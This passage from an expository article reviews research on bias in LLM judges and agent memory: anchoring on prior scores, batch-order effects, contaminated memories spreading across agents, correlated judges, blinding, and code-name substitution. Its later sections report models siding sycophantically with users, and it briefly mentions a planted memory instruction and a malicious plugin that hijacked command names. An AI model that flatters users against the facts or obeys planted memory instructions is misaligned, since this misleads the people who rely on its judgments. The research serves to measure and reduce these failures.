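In a first test on a single summary, neither of two changes to the prompt reduced the total effect of a prior score on GPT-4.1's rating. With no special instruction, a prior score lowered the rating by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.63 points when the prompt told the model to reason through each criterion step by step, and 0.46 when it warned the model to disregard earlier scores. The warning did stop the rating from following the size of the prior score, so a test that compared only high and low prior scores would have made the warning look effective.

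The warning worked better on the 219 marketing messages. Accuracy was 74% with or without the wrong label, and GPT-4.1 switched only 7 of 163 correct answers to that label. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy still fell by about five points. An instruction that works on one task can therefore fail on another, even with the same model.

None of these experiments used the strongest models of December 2026. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on other irrelevant cues. Swapping the order of two answers often changed older judges' verdicts but hardly affected the newer judges, although some other cues still affected them. The tests didn't include earlier verdicts, so they are only indirect evidence that newer models might be less affected by those.

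*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) finds that judges able to gather their own evidence still show confirmation bias. It also points out that most research on judges' biases has studied judges that could only read, as in the experiments above. An agent that can investigate, such as a code reviewer that can run the program, might still rely less on an old score than those judges did.

### When an earlier score should count

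The prior scores in the main experiment were random, but real ones usually aren't. A change that has already failed review is more likely than average to be faulty, so a judge who hears of the failure should become more doubtful. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that prior scores can even help human raters whose individual judgments vary a lot. It can therefore be reasonable for a judge to lower its score because of an earlier one, but a judge that reacts equally to prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 is probably giving them the wrong weight.

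Whether hiding earlier labels improves accuracy depends on how good those labels are, as the marketing messages show. The classifier had labeled the first group of messages wrong and the second group right. Without seeing any labels, GPT-4.1 got 48 of the first group and 167 of the second right, or 215 of 441 overall. Seeing the classifier's wrong labels cut the 48 to 25. In normal use, GPT-4.1 would also see the correct labels for the second group, which would have to raise the 167 to at least 190 to make up for the loss. That is possible, but the researchers only showed wrong labels, so it is unknown whether hiding the labels would improve overall accuracy.

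Even if the labels did help, showing them to the second judge would risk double counting. Suppose two equally reliable judges score the same text separately and give it 4.2 and 3.0. Their average, 3.6, weights both opinions equally. If the second judge had seen the first score and moved its own score toward it, the average would count the first opinion twice. Software can combine the scores afterwards, so the second judge doesn't need to see the first score.

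When an author resubmits a change, the old score describes code that no longer exists. The reason for the rejection is more useful, because if the first reviewer found a missing lock, the second can check whether the author has added it.

Verdicts on other items can matter too. A panel that can fund only five proposals has to compare all the ones it receives, so its verdict on one should depend on the others. Code review rarely requires this kind of comparison, because faults in ten earlier changes don't make the eleventh safer.

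### Fresh contexts, mixed orders and their costs

The most direct remedy is to judge each item in a fresh context. No earlier verdict can then influence the next one, unless persistent memory brings it back. The instructions have to be sent every time, but many AI companies store text that requests have in common and charge much less for reusing it. Xie and Alanwar compare the input costs per item:

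one item per request = cS + L
batch of k items = S/k + L

Here S is the length of the shared instructions in tokens, L is the length of an item in tokens, and c is the price of stored text as a fraction of the normal price. A batch is charged full price for its instructions. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens, stored text costs a tenth of the normal price and a batch holds 25 items. A 3,000-token code change then costs the equivalent of 3,200 full-price tokens when judged alone and 3,080 in a batch, a difference of 4%. A 100-token comment costs 300 alone and 180 in a batch, or two-thirds more alone. These figures leave out the model's output and the one-time cost of storing the instructions. To get the lower price, the shared text also has to come first, and some companies store it only above a minimum length.

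Judging each item in a fresh context makes the verdicts independent, but not always more accurate. Xie and Alanwar graded items in 15 random batches and compared each item's majority verdict with its verdict when graded alone. Where the two differed, the majority was more often right in four of ten combinations of model and task. Seeing other items may help a judge apply a consistent standard. A developer could get some of that benefit by including the same few worked examples in the instructions for every item.

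Mixing the order of a batch takes less compute than judging each item in a fresh context, but it only partly works. In the March experiment, three small models judged all the items on a topic in one conversation. When approvals and rejections alternated, verdicts no longer drifted as the conversation went on, but they still differed from fresh-context verdicts by about 12 points on average. The drift in the sorted batches is hard to interpret because the bad items all came last.

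Li and Ding tested a more careful arrangement in which, over several batches, each item appears equally often in every position and follows every other item equally often. In simulations with six items, this raised the chance of picking the best item by one to three percentage points for a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not raise it for one modelled on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Repeating a batch in several orders and taking a majority vote still leaves much of the problem. Xie and Alanwar found that 52% to 60% of the disagreements between batches remained after nine orders, which cost nine times as much. Voting evens out the effects of order, but each item is still judged alongside the same other items.

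For clear-cut items, batching may do so little harm that the saving is worthwhile. A developer can check this by having the model judge each item in a sample alone and in two different random batches, then counting how many decisions change. This test doesn't require knowing the right answers.

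## How stored conclusions spread to later tasks, other users and other agents

A fresh context keeps out an old verdict only if the agent hasn't saved it. Suppose the reviewing agent rejects a change to a payments program because a test failed, then stores the note "changes to the payments code tend to be unsafe". The test failed because a server was briefly down. The same agent may read the note next week. Agents working for other people may read it too, and any of them may write new notes that build on it.

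Dror distinguishes two ways bias spreads through a criminal case. In a bias cascade, one piece of biasing information reaches several people. An investigator who knows about a suspect's criminal record may mention it to a fingerprint examiner and to witnesses. In a bias snowball, each biased person adds something that biases the next. A DNA analyst who knows that an eyewitness picked out the suspect may lean towards a match, and a fingerprint examiner may then hear about both the identification and the DNA result. The examiner may count the identification twice, because it also influenced the DNA result, and a jury can make the same mistake.

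The payments note starts a cascade if several reviewers read it, and a snowball if they also reject more changes because of it and store those rejections as further evidence. Once someone discovers the mistake, deleting the original note stops a cascade from going further, but after a snowball the newer notes remain, and none of them mentions the server.

### Reuse by the same agent

When a new task closely resembles one stored in an agent's memory, the agent's output often closely resembles the stored output. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They studied three agents, running mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. Before each task, software retrieved one to four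 similar past tasks and showed them to the agent as examples.

Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples. The researchers then compared four rules for what to add after each task. The strictest rule admitted only outputs that passed a check against the known correct answer, which stood in for a careful human reviewer. The 2025 version of the paper gives these success rates:

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
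|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that an LLM judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, though the network agent's rate barely changed. To test whether errors in memory were to blame, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced its own stored paths with correct ones. The corrected examples gave better results from the start, and the gap widened over time for the agents that stored everything or relied on the LLM judge. Errors accumulate because the agent copies a flawed path, adds an error of its own and stores the result, which it can then copy in later tasks. Under the strictest rule, the gap narrowed, and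 after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own examples than with the correct ones.

The LLM judge was a poor filter. It let the hospital agent store about 1,780 of its 2,392 answers, but the agent got only about 750 right, so more than half of the stored answers must have been wrong. Accuracy was still nearly double what it was when nothing was added to memory, so a flawed memory can be better than a small one. But on the driving task, using the judge was worse than adding nothing. The strictest rule did best on all three tasks, but using it in practice would require someone to check every output.

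The published paper proposes a check that takes less work, which uses the results of later tasks to label old memories. If tasks that retrieve a certain record keep failing, the software deletes the record. When the later tasks were evaluated accurately, this rule raised the hospital agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the LLM judge evaluated them, it lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. The check therefore saves labeling work only if the system already has a reliable way to tell success from failure. Some records also seemed correct but made misleading examples, so removing false entries isn't enough.

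A code reviewer would get such labels for only some of its decisions. A faulty change that it approves may crash the program and reveal the mistake, but nobody runs a sound change that it rejects, so the note about unsafe payments code could survive indefinitely.

### Lessons from bad luck

An agent can also draw a false lesson from a good decision that turned out badly by chance. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, each offering two tools. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed with a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published method for turning an agent's runs into memories.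 A fresh session of the same model read the log, the earlier run's result and the lesson, then chose a tool for the next run.

The lesson contained no evidence about the tools beyond the log and the earlier result, which the model could already see. Even so, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs with the lesson in memory, compared with 0.4% when the memory was an irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki also ran versions in which the better tool had succeeded, to measure how much more the outcome mattered when the model had a lesson about it:

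(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The first bracket is the difference between failure and success when the model read a lesson written from that outcome, and the second is the same difference when it read the irrelevant fact.

Nakayashiki ran the experiment in October 2026 on 11 models, most of them much newer than those in other studies of agent memory. The table shows how often eight of the 11 chose the worse tool after the better one had failed. The last two columns give the rates for lessons written under changed instructions.

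| Model | Lesson | Irrelevant fact | Lesson, same instruction after success or failure | Lesson, told to judge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
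| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

The other three models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, never chose the worse tool in these conditions. Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether these three wrote better lessons or were better at ignoring bad ones. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was to be expected from a tool that fails about one time in eight.

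A sensible lesson can mislead a later session. For example, after a backup tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the other tool in the same run. That is good advice for rescuing a failing run, but the next session applied it to the first choice of a new run and picked the less reliable tool.

Not all of the 11.2 points represent clear mistakes. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the tasks where the log included a note that failures were independent, one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half. Without that note, it may be reasonable to treat a tool that has just failed as possibly still broken. But that was equally true when the memory held an irrelevant fact instead of the lesson, and the model then almost never switched.

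Good luck had almost no effect. When the worse tool had happened to succeed, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% without. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank uses different instructions after a failure. The model must work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. Telling the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the average rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both outcomes, with the option of recommending no change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much. Both might also stop a model from learning that a tool really has broken, but Nakayashiki didn't test this.

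The experiment also included a planted memory with an instruction to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never followed that instruction in 1,024 runs, but its own lessons led it to use the worse tool in 12.5% of runs. A security test that checked only planted instructions would have missed this problem.

### Later agents and an evaluator's taste

Memories can also carry the preferences of whoever judged the earlier work. In *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), an agent wrote four answers to each open-ended question, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which one to store. A second agent then answered other questions using either these memories or memories chosen by an unbiased evaluator. Liu scored both sets of answers and measured the distance between the two score distributions, where zero meant that the preference had not spread.

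For DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10) when the memory system stored answers in full. It fell to 2.03 when a model summarised them first, presumably because summaries of long answers are short. This is a cascade, since one preference passes from the evaluator to the memory and then to the second agent. The experiment couldn't produce a snowball because Liu didn't let the second agent add memories of its own.

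The other results were negative. The distance was 0.00 in three runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro and in the only run of Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for answers that cite authorities didn't spread in any of 15 runs. The paper's abstract gives a distance of 11.45 for this preference, but that figure comes from one earlier run that Liu could not reproduce.

Liu's conclusion that newer models are immune to the length preference rests on weak evidence. The experiments set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time. The four candidate answers may therefore have been almost identical, giving the evaluator little basis for preferring one. In that case the biased and unbiased memories would have been almost the same, and a distance of zero would show only that the preference never entered the memory. Liu notes that the evaluator scored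 the candidates about equally in early runs with the authority preference.

The positive result is also hard to interpret. The answers that the biased evaluator chose averaged 298 words, only eight more than the others. The paper defines the evaluator's basic scores as lying between 0 and 1, so it is unclear what a distance of 13.18 means in practice. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a preference can spread through memory in one model, but it doesn't show how much that matters.

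### Other users of the same memory

An agent with shared memory can apply one user's definition to other users' questions, as in the earlier example of the two meanings of "last year". In another case from Yang and colleagues, a user asks a hospital-records agent for the most frequent lab tests and tells it to count microbiology cultures as lab tests for a clinical dashboard. The agent writes code that searches both kinds of record, then stores the question and the code. When another user later asks for the five most frequent lab tests, the agent reuses the code and returns a list that includes cultures, although this user never asked for them and can't see where the definition came from.

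Yang and colleagues tested the same agent that Xiong and colleagues studied, running it on GPT-4o. They used two medical databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, and three kinds of convention. Some conventions changed the meaning of a term, as with the lab tests. Others changed how the agent presented or transformed a result, for example by having it report a count only as "zero" or "nonzero". The rest changed the procedure, for example by having the agent count each patient only once.

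As a remedy, the researchers had a language model rewrite each record before it entered the shared memory, removing anything that applied only to the original user. If the model couldn't separate the two, it stored nothing. The table shows how often another user's convention changed the agent's output before and after this cleaning:

| Kind of convention | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a term | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% |
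| Transformation of a result | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% |
| Procedure | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% |
| All | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% |

Cleaning worked much better for an agent in a simulated Slack workspace, where the rate fell from 57% to 6%. The shared memory there consisted of ordinary messages, so removing a sentence removed the convention. The hospital agent also stored code. Cleaning could remove the sentence about microbiology cultures but leave the code that searched for them, which the agent then copied. Procedures were hardest to remove because they were often spread across a whole program, with no single line to delete.

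These percentages are rough, because the researchers wrote only 34 conventions and some cells in the table rest on at most 27 runs. But the difference between messages and code has an obvious explanation, and it suggests developers should check everything a memory system stores, including the parts that aren't prose.

Users would rarely notice the errors. On eICU, nearly all the failures were wrong answers that looked normal. On MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer, so the user could at least see that something had gone wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest labelling each stored item with the user and task it came from, and having the agent write new code from a cleaned description instead of copying the old code. They haven't tested either idea.

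Each test had one source and one later user, so it measured only one step of a cascade. In a working system, the agent might also store the second user's wrong list of lab tests as a new example. Deleting the first user's record would then leave a copy of that user's definition under the second user's name, even though the second user never asked for it.

### Chains of agents

When agents work in sequence, each one can pass a bias directly to the next. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) studies this as part of a wider problem, the hidden material that remains after an agent's session ends. Besides text in memory files, this material can include a tool that stays registered under a name until somebody removes it. Until the developers of AutoGPT, an early agent program, fixed the problem in 2023, a malicious plugin could register itself under the name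 of a legitimate command, survive a restart and intercept later calls to that command. An outdated tool could persist in the same way without any attacker.

Wang tested 20 models and found that all of them were susceptible to some kind of contamination. How long the contamination lasted depended on its content. In all ten runs with Llama 3.1 8B, a false fact had stopped affecting the model by the tenth turn, but a preference or an instruction still affected it. What a model learned in training can contradict a false fact, but usually not a preference. The note about the payments code is closer to a preference, because the model probably knows nothing about that program except what is in its context.

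The results for personas, the characters a model adopts, are inconsistent. The abstract of *Persistent Semantic Entities* reports that personas persisted in full for ten turns, but Wang's conference slides show their effect falling from nine in ten runs to one in ten.

In a chain of five agents, the rate of contamination by a preference rose from 25% to 75%. Wang describes this as compounding, which sounds like a snowball. But a cascade could produce nearly the same figures. If each agent had a 25% chance of picking up the preference, and every agent after that kept it, the share affected by the fifth agent would be

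1 − (1 − 0.25)⁵ = 0.76

In this calculation, no agent strengthens the bias or adds a new one. We can't tell from the two percentages which process was at work. Either way, a longer chain gives a bias more chances to enter.

Wang also tested ways of catching the contamination. Asking a model to reflect on its answer with the contaminated text still in its context didn't help, and sometimes made the contamination slightly worse. A verifier that used the same model without that text reduced contamination by 20% to 79% across eight models, with a median of about 37%. The 79% was an outlier from Gemini Flash-Lite. Quarantining new material until it passed a check worked better, reducing contamination by 57% to 100%.

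Giving the verifier its own context helps, but in a typical model more than half of the contamination remained. The verifier did best when it could check against the model's own knowledge. It did less well on preferences, which are also the kind of contamination that lasts. If one agent passes on the claim that payments code is unsafe, a verifier with a clean context must see the code or the failed test to tell that the claim lacks support.

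### Summaries that hide hostility

Long chains of agents often pass on summaries instead of full conversations, which makes a bias harder to trace. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) simulated Reddit-style political discussions. The first agent had instructions to be hostile in one version and constructive in the other, while the later agents had the same ordinary instructions in both. After each message, a model updated a short summary for the next agent. Software scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as toxic.

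With GPT-4o-mini writing both the messages and the summaries, every summary in 200 pairs of discussions passed the filter. But the replies that followed were more toxic if the first agent had been hostile. The researchers measured the difference as

G = E[reply toxicity | summary passes, hostile start] − E[reply toxicity | summary passes, constructive start]

where E means the average. The result was 0.141 − 0.001 = 0.140. The researchers call this memory laundering, because the summary drops the insults but keeps the sense of a fight between two sides.

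The summaries accounted for only part of that gap, since each agent also saw the message it was replying to. When agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097. The gap also depended on the model, and with Llama 3.1 8B it was only 0.015 even when agents saw both. The researchers had told the summariser to capture the tone of the discussion as well as its main points. Summaries might pass on less hostility if the prompt asked only for the participants' claims, but the experiment didn't test this.

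Filtering worked best before summarisation. Redacting toxic messages before the model summarised them cut the gap from 0.140 to 0.0004. Rewriting toxic summaries afterwards only cut it to 0.086, because the filter misses hostility in summaries that it scores as harmless. In code review, "this author is an idiot who never listens" might become "there has been repeated disagreement with the author over feedback". A filter for abusive language wouldn't stop the second version, but that version could still make the next reviewer less patient. If that reviewer's irritated comments then go into the next summary, the hostility builds even though the original insult has disappeared.

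### Why agreement can be weak evidence

A common safeguard is to ask several judges and trust the answer if they agree. Dror compares such checks to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an error gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Judges who share a bias can all miss the same error. In April 2024, an Oregon court refused to let prosecutors tell a jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions before starting.

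The cost of shared errors can be calculated. Suppose n judges score the same code change, each with errors of variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average score is

Var(average) = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the judges were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

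n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For seven judges with a correlation of 0.5, this is

7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75

If each judge's score is typically off by one point, the average of seven scores is typically off by 0.38 points when the judges' errors are independent and by 0.76 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2 here. A correlation of 0.5 arises if half of the variance in each judge's errors comes from something they share, such as a note they have all read, even if they don't copy one another.

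Unanimous verdicts can be even more misleading. Suppose a judge approves 90% of sound changes and 30% of faulty ones, so one approval is 3 times as likely if the change is sound. Seven approvals from independent judges would be 3⁷ = 2,187 times as likely. Now suppose that the judges decide independently only half the time, and the other half they all follow one shared impression, which is as accurate as a single judge. Their verdicts then have a correlation of 0.5, and the likelihood ratio for seven approvals is

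(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9⁷) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁷) ≈ 4.6

If one change in five is faulty before review, a single approval lowers the chance of a fault to about 1 in 13. Seven approvals from these judges lower it only to about 1 in 19. An overseer who assumed the judges were independent would estimate the chance at about 1 in 8,700.

Both calculations assume the shared error is random, too harsh on some changes and too lenient on others. But a contaminated note may bias every judgment in the same direction. If the payments note lowers each judge's score by one point, the average of seven scores is also one point too low, and adding more judges won't correct it.

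Agreement alone can't reveal whether the judges' errors are correlated, because judges agree both when they are right and when they share a mistake. A developer can estimate the correlation by giving the judges changes with known faults and comparing the judges' errors. The judges should have the same memories in this test as in real use. Giving each judge a fresh context would remove the correlation that memories cause, but not the mistakes that copies of one model share because of their training.

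By the same arithmetic, an eighth judge adds much more if its errors are unrelated to those of the other seven. Such a judge raises the effective number from 1.75 to 2.75, provided that the overseer gives its score more weight than any of the others. An eighth judge that has read the same note raises the effective number to only 1.78.

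## Telling an agent to ignore information, and removing it

If a reviewer's notes call the payments code unsafe, a developer can tell the reviewer to ignore that note or keep it out of the reviewer's context window. An instruction takes only one sentence and deletes nothing that might be useful later, but such instructions don't always work. GPT-5.4 still followed many irrelevant memories after its system prompt told it to ignore them, and a warning against using earlier scores helped GPT-4.1 on one task but not on another.

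People also struggle to ignore information when asked to. In research on hindsight bias, people who know how an event turned out misjudge what they would have expected beforehand, even when told to correct for the bias. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do better.

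### Instructions to ignore race and gender

The main experiment used 65 scenarios, each requiring a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. "Yes" always favours the person. Christian and Mazor wrote each scenario as a template and filled in every combination of two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and called the person "they". Versions of the same scenario differ only in these details and the grammar that goes with them.

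The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and GPT-4.1, both much older than the strongest models of December 2026. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes", which is more sensitive than counting its answers. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every candidate a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The lean towards "yes" is the difference between two logits:

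L = logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln[P(yes) / P(no)]

If L is 0, the two answers are equally likely. If L is 1, "yes" has a 73% probability (ignoring all other words), and if L is 3, it has a 95% probability. Each extra logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7.

The table shows the average distance between L with race and gender in the prompt and L without them:

| What the prompt asked | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
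|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The worst was the one that asked directly for the blinded answer.

A gap of 3.85 logits changes the odds by a factor of 47, but whether it changes the decision depends on where the model starts. If the model starts at L = 1, a drop of 3.85 takes "yes" from 73% to about 5%. If it starts at L = 10, the same drop leaves "yes" at 99.8%. We therefore can't tell from the average gap how many people would have received a different decision.

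A larger gap also doesn't always mean more discrimination. Suppose L is 0 for a blinded scenario. If a model gives men +1 and women −1, the gap is only 1, but the model treats men and women differently. If an instruction then moves both to +3, the difference between them disappears and the gap grows to 3. The instructions in the experiment similarly reduced the average differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people under the first three. The instructions also made Qwen more likely to say "yes" overall. The equivalent in code review would be a reviewer that treats all authors alike but approves more faulty changes from everyone.

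The direction of bias could also reverse in individual cases. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits when asked directly. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race or gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits.

Some of the increase in the gap may have come from the instructions themselves. The researchers seem to have compared every condition with the same 65 blinded answers, which came from prompts with no such instruction. A sentence about discrimination might make a model more generous to everyone, whether or not it knows the person's race. Adding the same sentence to the blinded prompts would have measured this effect. Either way, no instruction recovered the answer the model gave when it didn't know the person's race.

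The last row of the table matters most for agents. The researchers asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race or gender, then inserted a perfect rewrite as if the model had written it. They also told it to imagine it had never seen the original. This removed the statistically significant differences between groups, but GPT-4.1 now said "yes" too readily and Qwen said "no" too readily. Giving a reviewer a clean summary of a case does not blind it if the original is still in its context window.

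### A blinded copy of the same model

Christian and Mazor next gave each model a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh-context copy of the same model and returns the copy's answer. When the prompt told the models to ignore race and gender, Qwen called the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When the prompt asked what they would have decided without knowing them, the rates were 8% and 35%. Telling the models not to discriminate produced almost no calls. Given these rates, a developer who wants a blinded opinion shouldn't rely on the model to ask for one.

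The prompts that the models wrote for their copies also sometimes revealed the person's gender or race. GPT-4.1 never stated either outright, but when it was told to ignore them, 33% of its prompts contained a gendered pronoun such as "he" or "she". Among Qwen's prompts, 78% contained one, 16% stated the person's gender and 8% stated their race. Sometimes the model passed on the facts but left out the question, as if the copy had read the earlier conversation.

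To find out what models do with a properly blinded opinion, the researchers wrote the redacted prompts themselves. They measured how often each copy said "yes", and how the original model answered after hearing "yes" or "no" from it. If b is the probability that the copy says "yes", the original model's overall probability is

P(yes) = b × P(yes | copy said yes) + (1 − b) × P(yes | copy said no)

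Suppose the copy answers "yes" 60% of the time, and the original model then answers "yes" 98% of the time after a "yes" and 5% of the time after a "no". The original's overall rate of "yes" answers is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.61, almost the same as the copy's 0.60. Both models tested deferred to their copies in this way. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with any instruction alone, and no group had a significant advantage.

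This success depended on redactions that the researchers had prepared from a template. The models' own redactions were much worse, and Christian and Mazor leave the task of improving them to later work. The method also needs an extra model call for each decision, which adds cost and delay.

### Disputes that involve the user

The same researchers tested sycophancy with 60 disputes, such as two roommates arguing over when to wash the dishes. In each prompt, they gave the model both sides' full accounts and asked it to choose between "You" and "Them". They varied only which account belonged to the user and which came first, so a preference for the user couldn't come from the facts.

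They measured how much a model's support for one side changed when that side became the user's. An unbiased model would score 0. GPT-4.1 averaged 9.34 logits and Qwen 16.10. The score is the difference between a pull towards one side and an equal pull towards the other, so GPT-4.1's pull in each direction was about 4.7 logits, which would make it side with the user 99% of the time in an evenly balanced dispute. However, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes.

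Instructions had little effect on Qwen, whose score stayed above 11 logits in every condition. Most of them lowered GPT-4.1's score to between 2.5 and 6.6. The exception was an instruction not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, which lowered the score to −5.94, a bias against the user nearly two-thirds as large as the original bias in the user's favour.

For the blinded copies, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced sycophancy far more than any instruction did, but didn't remove it, because the models sometimes overruled their copies. GPT-4.1 followed its copy 83% of the time when the copy's answer suited the user and 76% when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. (The paper gives Qwen an overall rate of 85%, which can't be an average of those two, so at least one of the three figures must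 be wrong or on a different basis.)

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they saw an unbiased answer and rejected it. This is a stronger conclusion than the results support. A model would produce the same pattern if it gave some weight to its own first impression, which already favours the user, and some to the copy's answer. It wouldn't need to recognise that impression as biased.

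A developer can prevent the original model from overriding the copy by having software return the copy's verdict directly. That makes sense for a reviewer whose only job is to judge the code. If the original model has relevant facts that the copy lacked, the developer may prefer to allow overrides and record them. The record would contain the exact prompt sent to the copy, the copy's answer and the final decision, so anyone checking a verdict could find any leaks or overrides.

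### Replacing names with codes

A blinded copy may still recognise a famous project's name from its training and assume the code is good. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) describes a way to reduce this effect by replacing names with coded labels.

Software first lists every name in the data that the model might know, such as a gene, a company or an author. It replaces each name with a code, such as Gene_088, and uses the same code throughout so that the model can still connect facts from different tables. The analyst then looks for other details that could reveal an identity and removes them or makes them less precise. Next, the software shuffles the rows and sends the coded data to the model in a fresh session. A separate session gets the same data with the real names, and comparing the two results measures how much the names mattered. Finally, the software translates the codes back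 into names.

Cuccarese developed the method for choosing genes that new cancer drugs might target. For each of four cancers, Claude received seven numerical features for 100 genes and ranked the best 20, using only those features. These are the largest changes the paper lists, along with KRAS, one of the best-known cancer genes:

| Gene | Cancer | Rank with a code | Rank with its name |
|---|---|---|---|
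| KRAS | Colorectal | 5 | 1 |
| PTEN | Glioblastoma (brain) | 15 | 3 |
| RNF43 | Pancreatic | 20 | 6 |
| DPP8 | Glioblastoma (brain) | 3 | 9 |
| SCN1A | Colorectal | 2 | 11 |
| KCNH7 | Colorectal | 6 | 17 |

When Claude could see the name KRAS, it justified the top rank by citing existing drugs against the gene. The supplied data didn't mention any drugs, so that reason must have come from training.

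On average, the two top-20 lists shared 84% of their genes, so about three genes in twenty differed. Across the four cancers, both sets of lists included 11 targets that already have approved drugs. However, each cancer had only one run with codes and one with names, so there is no way to tell how many of the differences were due to chance. Claude's comment about drugs is better evidence that names mattered than the percentage.

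A second test asked the model to pick the 20 best-value investments from about 500 large American companies, using only financial figures. Over five runs, an average of 7 of the 20 picks changed when the model saw the companies' stock symbols. Cuccarese calls the bias systematic because two companies rose in the rankings in four of the five runs. But a company whose rank was equally likely to rise or fall would rise in at least four of five runs about 19% of the time, so a few of the many companies tested would do so by chance. This test also lacked the obvious comparison of how much two coded runs differ from each other.

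Codes don't always hide an identity. As Cuccarese points out, a gene mutated in 42% of colorectal cancers is almost certainly KRAS, and that figure was in the data. Claude may have recognised KRAS despite the code, because one of its justifications for the coded gene mentions mutations in a particular part of the protein, which none of the seven features describes. Cuccarese rescaled the companies' figures by industry, because size and industry together can identify most of the largest companies.

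Replacing names with codes can also hide useful information. Drugs against KRAS do exist, and a company choosing what to develop would want to know that. Drug names ending in "-mab" identify antibodies, so replacing them with codes removes information about how the drugs work. Cuccarese doesn't claim that coded rankings are better and recommends the comparison mainly as an audit. In a code review, a developer could replace the names of the project and its authors but would have to keep a function name such as "encrypt_password", because the reviewer needs to know what the function should do.

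### Filters that judge relevance

Replacing names with codes works in a table, but an agent's memory is mostly sentences. Screening them requires a relevance filter, such as the small model Dabas and colleagues used.

*OP-Bench* (2026) tests for misuse of memory with 1,700 questions based on long conversation histories. It covers three faults: bringing up irrelevant memories, agreeing with the user when the facts don't support it, and giving much the same answer to different questions. In one example, a software engineer asks what to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew, and the model may wrongly answer about programming. Human annotators kept a question only if a model's answer with memory seemed inappropriate compared with its answer without memory, so the scores don't estimate how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use.

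The first version of the paper proposed a filter called Self-ReCheck, which it defines as

M′ = {m ∈ M : f(q, m) = 1}

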